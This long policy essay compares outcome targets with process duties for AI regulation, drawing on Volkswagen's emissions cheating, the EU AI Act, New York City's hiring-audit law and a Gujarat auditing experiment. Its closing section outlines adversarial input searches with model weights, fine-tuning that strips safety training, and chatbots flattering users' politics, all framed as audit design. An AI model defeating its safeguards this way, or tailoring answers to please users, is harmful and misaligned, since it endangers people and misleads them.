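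Volkswagen is the best-known failure. American law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit, and regulators relied on a laboratory test that ran each car through a set sequence of speeds. Volkswagen had built its strategy on "clean diesel", but some of its engines could not meet the limit without losing performance, according to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*. The company installed software that recognised the test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University then used portable equipment to measure emissions from two of its models on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one model emitted up to 35 times the limit. The scandal led to a $14.7 billion judgment and the chief executive's resignation.

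In 1998, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines because their engines passed the official test but polluted more on the motorway. The manufacturers paid $83 million, then a record for the agency. Neither that penalty nor an explicit ban on "defeat devices" deterred Volkswagen from later cheating on emissions tests.

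The caps and the cars differed mainly in how they were tested. The packaging test has small children try to open a container, which is what the rule is meant to prevent, and a cap works the same way in a test as in a kitchen. The emissions test used a predictable substitute for driving, which the car's software could distinguish from real driving. AI systems are much more like the cars, since an online platform may be able to distinguish an auditor from an ordinary user.

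Volkswagen's fraud does not show that a process duty would have worked better, though. A company willing to write cheating software could presumably have written a false risk plan too, and no outsider with a measuring device could have exposed the lie. The road tests were decisive because there was a fixed limit to compare the results against. The case is a strong argument for measuring systems in real use, but a much weaker one against setting limits.

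### When each approach works

Outcome targets work well when a harm is common enough to count, the measure is close to the harm, and one limit makes sense for every system it covers. Someone must also be able to take the measurement in real use, or at least in a test that the system cannot recognise as one. Process duties suit harms that are rare, varied or still unknown. They also need companies to have a reason to act on what they find, because a regulator can check that a plan exists much more easily than whether it is any good.

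| System | Can a regulator count the harm? | Does one limit suit every use? | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking in cars | Yes, on a track and from crash records | Yes | Outcome target |
| Skin cancer detector | Yes, once biopsy results arrive | Mostly | Outcome target |
| Tool that sifts job applications | Selection rates, yes; wrongful rejections, rarely | For large employers | Outcome target plus process duties |
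| General-purpose chatbot | Only for specific harms | No | Process duties plus a few targets |
| Model that could help make biological weapons | No | No | Process duties |

Coglianese and Crum would accept much of this. They think it reasonable for an AI-assisted braking system to meet the same performance test as any other brakes, and they object only to uniform tests of AI as a whole. The main disagreement is about the cases in the middle of the table, where a regulator can measure part of the harm.

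### Regulatory markets

Under an ordinary outcome target, the regulated company decides how to meet the target. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving much of that job to a new industry of private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works for the AI company Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the details to industry standards hands political choices to people whom voters cannot remove.

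In their model, the government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. It then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve those outcomes. Every car company must buy regulation from one of them and may switch to another. A private regulator can write rules, inspect its clients and, if the government authorises it, fine them. It might take data straight from the cars and use machine learning to find dangerous behaviour. The government measures the results across each regulator's clients and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if those results are poor.

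The design relies on competition. Car companies want cheap regulation that doesn't delay them, so a private regulator that finds a less burdensome way to reach the required accident rate will win business. This gives investors a reason to pay for better methods of oversight, which Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to develop. Countries could also license different regulators without agreeing on common rules. One might accept a regulator that examines the training data for face recognition, and another might insist on statistical tests of the finished product.

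One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. The licence is supposed to prevent this by setting a minimum that regulators may not undercut, but this works only if a lenient regulator is likely enough to lose its licence. Suppose a private regulator could earn an extra $5 million a year by going easy on its clients, and its licence is worth $40 million. Going easy on them is profitable unless the government has at least a one in eight chance each year of noticing and revoking the licence.

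Hadfield and Clark give two examples that support the objection. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had protection from liability for their mistakes and no formal government oversight. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation authority relied on inadequate and badly underfunded oversight of work it had delegated. They reply that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and that rival regulators would have a reason to report one another. They accept that none of this works if a government does not want to regulate or will not pay for the staff.

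The model has a statistical advantage. If 200 small employers with 300 applicants each used the same private regulator, the government could judge that regulator on 60,000 applicants, while each employer alone would be too small to assess. However, the average could obscure one bad employer's results.

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory model is weakest for the most advanced AI systems, the case they work out in most detail. They propose private regulators that would attack AI models to find out whether the models could help terrorists make biological weapons. Since nobody can count attacks that did not happen, the required outcome becomes "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable, as judged by an expert group. The experts would in effect be assessing the regulators' methods, which greatly weakens the claim that the scheme regulates by outcomes. Hadfield and Clark also say that a market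 needs more than two or three companies to regulate, and few companies build the most advanced models. Driverless cars or hiring software would be better places to try the scheme.

### The EU AI Act: a required result without a number

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most developed set of duties for what it calls high-risk systems. These include many systems used in education, public services and policing, and AI in products such as medical scanners. The Act's core is management-based, requiring companies to run a continuous process of risk management, but it also sets requirements for results. Article 15, for example, requires systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy".

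The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy here means how well a system does the job it was built for, not the share of its answers that are correct. Its example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that always answered "no" would reach the same figure. An app that caught 95% of the cancers and raised a false alarm for 10% of healthy people would be right only 90% of the time, yet far more useful. One percentage could not sensibly cover every high-risk system, and even for melanoma somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each early diagnosis.

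For now, the company that develops the system makes that decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended and says the developer is responsible for judging the risk and choosing how to address it. The developer must document which accuracy measures it used, why they are appropriate, and what accuracy it expects overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases it may also certify its own compliance. National authorities will eventually be able to impose fines of up to €15 million, but to punish a developer for poor accuracy, they would first have to argue about what "appropriate" meant.

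### Whether European standards set numbers

EU product law normally leaves technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but few will want to give up that presumption. A minimum accuracy in a harmonised standard would therefore work almost like a legal threshold.

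The European Commission has not required standards to set numerical targets. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls harmonised standards "performance-based" but also allows specifications based on technology, process or methodology, and it asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" only where applicable.

Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286, has legal effect so far. It sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning how a company organises and controls its own work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). These requirements concern procedures, and no harmonised standard sets a minimum accuracy.

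The remaining standards will probably be procedural as well. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the work on accuracy to cover how companies choose, measure and document their metrics, and to let companies decide what level is acceptable. Standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions, and experts do not agree on thresholds. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the EU had adopted one international standard on robustness, a system's ability to cope with errors and unusual conditions. It describes that standard as highly generic, with only an overview of ways to assess neural networks. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité includes a draft on "evaluation methods" for computer vision, which also sounds procedural, although the draft could change.

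China has shown that a government can set numerical targets quickly. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The developer must compile the questions, at least 500 of each kind, so a chatbot could answer 25 of 500 questions it should refuse and still pass. Letting developers write their own tests invites the kind of gaming seen with diesel engines. A precise threshold also makes a goal easier to enforce whether or not the goal is good, and the rules behind this standard require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

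The European timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was one reason for the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk management standard was still a draft that autumn, and Germany's standards body held a public consultation on it until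 11 November.

Few members of the public are likely to have joined in, since DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of that draft, costs at least €173.40. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards, but that case concerned finished ones. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), called on the Commission to make the drafting more transparent. Hadfield and Clark would say that openness is not enough, because private experts should not be settling political questions. That objection is strongest for standards on discrimination and much weaker for those on, say, the format of a log file.

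### Mixed designs

A law can combine both approaches. Galisai (2026) proposes two layers of European standards. General standards would specify what every developer must do and what evidence to keep, and separate profiles for each sector would set the thresholds. A profile for skin cancer detectors could set a minimum share of melanomas to catch, which would be meaningless for a hiring tool. This fits the Act's structure well, but someone would still need the authority to choose the thresholds in each profile.

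A law can also combine specific rules with a general duty to manage risk. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves, while its developer remains responsible for finding less obvious dangers. They would also impose stricter duties on companies with a bad record, for example by requiring more frequent monitoring or the regulator's approval of their plans.

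The law could also hold companies to their own accuracy figures. The AI Act already requires developers to state the accuracy they expect, including for particular groups. If a developer stated that its detector would catch 95% of melanomas in people with dark skin and it caught 80% in use, an authority could treat the shortfall as a breach without first deciding what "appropriate" means. Developers would be tempted to promise less, though hospitals comparing products would put some pressure on them not to.

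The most useful combination for audits is probably a process duty that becomes an outcome target once an audit finds a gap. Suppose the law required every large employer to test its hiring software each year. An employer whose results showed no clear gap would only have to keep the records. If the whole confidence interval for the impact ratio lay below 0.8, as it would for the sifting tool with 30,000 applicants, the employer would have to justify the tool. If it could not, the regulator would set a ratio for it to reach within a year, measured on real applicants, and fine it if it missed the target. Meta's targets arose in roughly this way, after an investigation and a lawsuit. Colorado's draft for insurers includes only the process duty.

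This design sets targets only where someone has already found a problem and a way to measure it, so the regulator does not have to guess the right limit for every use in advance. The targets can also reflect what the company could realistically achieve. The design would not suit harms that must never happen. In the United States, a target defined by race would face the Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional objection.

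The larger difficulty is that companies would have a strong reason not to find a gap. An employer could avoid the second stage by choosing a flattering measure, testing a small sample or hiring a lenient auditor. The law would have to set the measure and the minimum sample in advance. It could also let a credible finding by an outside auditor trigger an official test, as the road tests did for Volkswagen.

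## New York City's hiring law: an audit requirement without an outcome target

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to get a yearly bias audit of some of the software they use to choose staff. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, was the first law to require such audits of commercial hiring tools. The law sets no target for the audit results, and employers have several ways to avoid finding or publishing gaps between groups.

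### What an employer has to do

The employer first decides whether its software counts as an "automated employment decision tool". According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the law covers software based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under rules written by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, software does this if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that result more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

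Suppose an employer weights a tool's score at 40% and two other factors, one of them an interview, at 30% each. The law covers the tool. If the employer raises the interview's weight to 45%, the law no longer covers it.

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. For tools that select or reject applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. The auditor uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

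The employer then posts a summary on its website and notifies candidates that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Groves reproduces the figures from one published audit, which the firm ConductorAI prepared for the broadcaster NBC. They include the following results for race and ethnicity.

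| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 941,554 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 796,447 | 48% | 0.96 |
| White | 1,457,444 | 46% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 470,904 | 45% | 0.89 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 29,612 | 43% | 0.85 |

The audit's lowest ratio is 0.82, for Native American men compared with Asian men. The audit covers about four million applicants, so it probably pools data from many employers, which the rules allow. The auditor could also have left out Native American applicants, because the rules permit audits to omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

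Because the law sets no minimum ratio, NBC could have posted a ratio of 0.4 and kept using the tool, subject only to other discrimination laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and applicants cannot sue an employer for breaking Local Law 144.

### How the law lost its reach

The bill the Council began work on in 2020 would have made the companies that sell hiring tools responsible for the audits. The final version made employers and employment agencies responsible instead. Groves attributes the change to lobbying. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, a companion paper to that report, attribute it mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most vendors are based elsewhere. Both explanations may be right. Groves describes the change as part of the rule-making, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment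 Decision Tools (AEDT)* summarises the 2021 law itself as a ban on use by employers and agencies, so the change probably happened before the department began writing its rules.

The shift left auditors dependent on vendors, which the law does not bind. Most employers rent their tools from these companies, which hold much of the data an auditor needs. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party".

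The definition of "substantially assist" also narrowed the law. The department published two drafts of its rules before issuing the final ones in April 2023, and the second draft drew 175 pages of written comments, by JD Supra's count. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments from that round. Vendors and hiring platforms generally thought the law too broad. Civil society groups, including some of the researchers, often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the condition, and the department kept it.

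The condition makes an employer's legal duties depend on how it describes its own decisions. Two employers can use identical software and have different obligations, and someone who applies to both cannot tell why only one has published an audit. An interviewee told Groves that an employer can always point out that "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something". A final human click does not exempt a tool that outweighs every other factor, but the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the employer's account of how it weighed those factors.

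### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

In late 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested how much a job seeker could find out (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct any mistakes.

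| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice that complied with the law as the researchers understood it. The sample came from leading internship providers and employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have published audits, which probably raised the 5% figure. However, the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent by email.

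These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have commissioned an audit and not published the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right.

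The interviews by Groves and colleagues give some reason to think that many were not. Between July 2023 and January 2024, the researchers sent 42 invitations and spoke to 17 people, most of whom conducted audits or helped companies prepare for them. (Groves's report also gives the number as 15, but the companion paper lists all 17.) Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Auditors would gain from stricter enforcement because they sell audits, and the interviews cannot show how common the practice was. But auditors are among the few people who would know about an unpublished audit.

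An employer has a good reason to keep a low ratio private, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue under federal or state discrimination law. The maximum fine for one violation adds up to $547,500 over a year, but an employer that expects no inspection may not worry about it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before their search began. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

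### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits themselves. The researchers searched for more than a year and found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and job. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which has taken legal action over hiring software, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

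They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues examined 13 different reports and found only nine low ratios among 386, or about 2.3%. The two results are compatible because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. The 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one. So far more tools would breach a law that applied the four-fifths rule to every ratio than a law that applied it to, say, the average.

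Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios only in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

#### Missing applicants

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not how those people fared. In 83% of the audits, auditors left out at least some applicants, and in several they left out more than they included.

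To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates that a group could have had. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, then

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 known Black applicants and 45% of white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.89. If the race of another 50 applicants is unknown, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and the impact ratio from 0.59 to 1.33. Both limits assume that all 50 are Black, with the tool rejecting all of them at the lower limit and selecting all of them at the upper limit.

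By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. This lower figure is the more useful guide, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

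Some employers had no demographic data. One auditor told Groves about a client that assumed half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are women. Other employers guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit.

#### Data from somewhere else

An employer's audit may contain little information about that employer. The rules allow auditors to pool results from several companies that use the same tool, as long as the employer contributes its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found matching results in audits of HireVue's tools that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had posted, and thought the results probably came from the same analyses. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data was the employer's own. If one company in the pool set an unusually harsh cut-off, the pooled ratio could easily hide it.

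Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports did. In one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores will on average favour no group, even if the real tool does.

The law also leaves auditors a good deal of choice about which real data to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors may exclude data from particular periods if they disclose the exclusion. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

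#### The wrong cut-off

The scoring rate can also miss disparities because it measures who scores above the median, and few employers advance half their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. An auditor who follows the rules would report an impact ratio of 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and they include 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

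Using the median as the cut-off also makes low ratios hard to reach. Half of all applicants score above it, so with two groups of equal size, the ratio falls below 0.8 only if one group's scoring rate is above 55.6% and the other's is below 44.4%. Much larger gaps are possible among the highest scorers. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring the gap across the range of scores and reporting the cut-offs that employers actually use.

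### Enforcement by complaint

The department relies on complaints to find employers that break the law. Complaints work well when people can see the violation, as when a shop's customers find an overcharge on a receipt. But an applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the law required one, and may never learn that a tool scored the application. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

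In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's telephone line for reaching its agencies, and 75% of the calls were sent to the wrong place and never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

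The department had also checked the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These may not all be breaches, and several could belong to one company, but the department needed no special powers to spot them because the documents were public. The Comptroller found that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

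All 32 companies had posted something. Checking their audits more carefully would improve what employers post, but it would not reach employers that post nothing. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, which would make those employers hard to pursue even if the department were more active.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI sells these audits and DLA Piper advises on compliance, so both have a business interest in that forecast. The department does not seem to have announced which of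 the changes it made in 2026. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, still presented the Comptroller's findings to employers as the main news about the law. Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, but it does not change how the department enforces the audit requirement.

### What the law achieved

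Local Law 144 gave auditors a standard calculation. ORCAA's 2020 audit of HireVue published no impact ratios, whereas anyone can now look up ratios for several HireVue tools. Gerchick and colleagues could combine audits from 11 firms in one dataset only because the firms had calculated much the same thing. The standard was still imprecise in places. Dividing by the highest group's rate can't produce a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

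Several auditors also said that the law had changed how their clients worked. Some companies wrote a proper description of their AI system for the first time, and staff outside the technical teams began to feel entitled to question how the company used it. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, from "we must have given you the wrong data" to acceptance. These auditors may be inclined to see progress because they often sell further advice on responsible AI, which two of them said was more lucrative than the audits. Their accounts are still plausible, since a company that has never calculated its selection rates will learn something from doing so.

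One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. That removes the risk of a biased algorithm, but the recruiters who took over may be more or less biased than the tools were. None of the studies can show whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows what employers' selection rates were before the law or what the unpublished audits contain.

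### Would a threshold alone have worked?

Adding a threshold to the existing law would probably have made it work worse, although critics often point out that the law lacks one, and Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one.

An employer whose audit produces a ratio of 0.73 currently risks a lawsuit by publishing it. If the law set a minimum of 0.8, publishing would also bring a fine or the loss of the tool, while the expected cost of not publishing would not rise. For an employer that thought it had a 1% chance of paying the maximum fine for a year, that cost would be $5,475. The employer could also give the interview slightly more weight and declare the tool exempt. The new penalty would therefore fall mainly on employers honest enough to publish, and more than half of their audits contained a low ratio.

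Some of those low ratios would be due to chance. A full audit like NBC's contains 23 ratios, three of which are always 1 because they belong to the comparison groups. If a fair tool had an independent 5% chance of falling below 0.8 on each of the other 20, it would fall below 0.8 on at least one of them 64% of the time. The real figure would differ because the ratios share the same applicants. A legislature would still have to say which ratios count and how many people each group needs. The 2% rule does not set a minimum number of people, so a group of six is large enough to include in an audit of 300 applicants.

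Each of the law's other weaknesses would also survive if the city repaired only one of them.

| If the city changed only this | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Add a minimum impact ratio | Employers have more reason to claim an exemption or withhold an audit |
| Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants | More tools need audits, but employers may keep using biased ones |
| Require better data and realistic cut-offs | The same few employers publish more reliable ratios |
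| Inspect employers without waiting for complaints | More audits appear, but disputes over exemptions continue |

The exemption seems the best place to start. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and would have the agency publish all the audits in one place. With both rules in place, using a scoring tool without a registered audit would clearly break the law. The agency would still have to learn which employers use such tools. Vendors know this, and one auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed proposed making vendors publish the audits of every employer that uses their product. A state or national law could impose that duty more easily than a city law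 could.

Once employers could no longer opt out so easily, a minimum ratio would be worth adding, because without one an employer could register a ratio of 0.5 every year and change nothing. Employers might then want a safe harbour, a promise that regulators will not punish them over results they publish honestly. Wright and colleagues note that no federal agency has offered one for these audits, and a regulator's promise might not stop applicants from suing.

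Vendors would object that a broad definition burdens employers whose software barely affects their decisions. Letting small employers rely on pooled results, for instance, might address this by keeping their audits cheap. A more serious worry is that employers would go back to recruiters' judgement, which nobody audits. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers also report results for the human alternative. Otherwise, an applicant who avoids a tool with an impact ratio of 0.85 cannot know whether the recruiter's ratio would be any higher.

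## Who audits, who pays and what they may see

If New York City set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, employers would choose and pay the auditors who checked compliance. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.73 would look for an auditor able to report 0.81, so the limit in practice would depend on what the most lenient auditor would approve. A regulator that relies on a target therefore has to decide who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may examine and who checks the auditor's work.

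### A field experiment in Gujarat

Much of the evidence on selection and payment comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of the state's dirtier plants have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

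Plants still got the results they wanted. Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but when independent engineers measured the same thing, 59% of their readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors had apparently skipped some measurements and made up the figures.

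The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

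Auditors overstated the share of readings within the legal limits by 29 percentage points under the old arrangement and by about five under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

The plants responded by cutting pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell by almost half.

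More surprisingly, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Under honest audits, the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and they may have done so because they were the most likely to be punished severely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a plant was slightly over a limit, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded ten times the limit.

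The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. The economists doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator a say in who audits which plant. J-PAL does not report whether auditors have stayed honest since then. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

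### What carries over to AI

An auditor who wants to keep an AI company as a client has the same conflict of interest as an auditor of textile mills, because both have a reason to please the company they audit. Gujarat's experience also suggests that certificates, rotation and the threat of disqualification do little if nobody repeats the auditors' measurements.

Audits could be easier to repeat in AI than in pollution control. A plant's pollution changes from day to day, so two accurate readings may differ. Last year's hiring records do not change, so a second auditor who calculates an impact ratio from them should get the same number as the first. But the second auditor must take the records directly from the employer's systems. Relying on a file prepared by the company being audited was the weakness of Guidehouse's checks on Meta.

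The small number of auditors and clients is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Suppose a team falsified all 15 of its reports and each had an independent one in five chance of a repeat visit. The chance of at least one visit would be

1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 0.96

An auditor with three AI clients would face only a 49% chance at the same rate of checking. To restore the 96%, a regulator would have to recheck about two-thirds of the audits.

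Paying auditors for accuracy would be hard when audits depend on judgement. A second pollution reading is a reasonable test of the first, but if two experts disagree about whether a company's safety plan is adequate, the regulator cannot assume the second is right. An accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for agreeing with the checker. Frequent random reassignment is also wasteful when auditors need months to understand a client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

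Honest audits would also achieve less where a bad result has no consequence. Under New York's law, better auditors would give the public more accurate ratios, but employers would not necessarily have a reason to change their tools.

*Frontier AI Auditing* considers several ways to pay for audits of the most advanced models without making auditors depend on their clients. The money could come from insurers, business customers in high-stakes industries, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. The proposal focuses most on insurers and regulators, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. That reasoning works for harms that lead to claims. But an applicant who never learns that software rejected them will not make a claim, so an insurer has little reason to pay for a careful bias audit. A levy or a public fund seems better for such harms.

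The proposal does not choose among these models because there is little evidence about any of them. It calls for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

### What each kind of access can establish

Even an honest auditor can miss a problem if they see too little of the system. The most basic form of access, often called black-box access, lets the auditor send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should have at least this, because it produces evidence of how the system actually behaves, whatever its documentation says. For example, an auditor could send the sifting tool pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the scores differ consistently, the auditor has found a problem without knowing how the software works.

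Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries are useful, but stress their limits. Queries can prove that a failure exists but not that there are no others, because nobody can try every input. They also test the product as a whole, so if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone might steal the model and run it without the filter.

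Internal access, or white-box access, includes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output. The auditor can then search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, which is usually much faster than guessing. (Secrecy is only a partial defence against such attacks. Researchers have broken into models with secret weights, including GPT-4, using attacks that they had worked out on models with public ones.)

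The auditor can also train the model a little further. Several studies found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. A model that refuses every dangerous question may therefore still contain dangerous knowledge, and further training is a direct way to check whether it does.

Internal access can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. As evidence against this, queries can only add examples in which the chatbot didn't change its answers. It is stronger evidence if the auditor examines the model's internal calculations and finds no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal. But these methods are imperfect, and Casper and colleagues describe the thorough analysis of large models as an unsolved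 problem.

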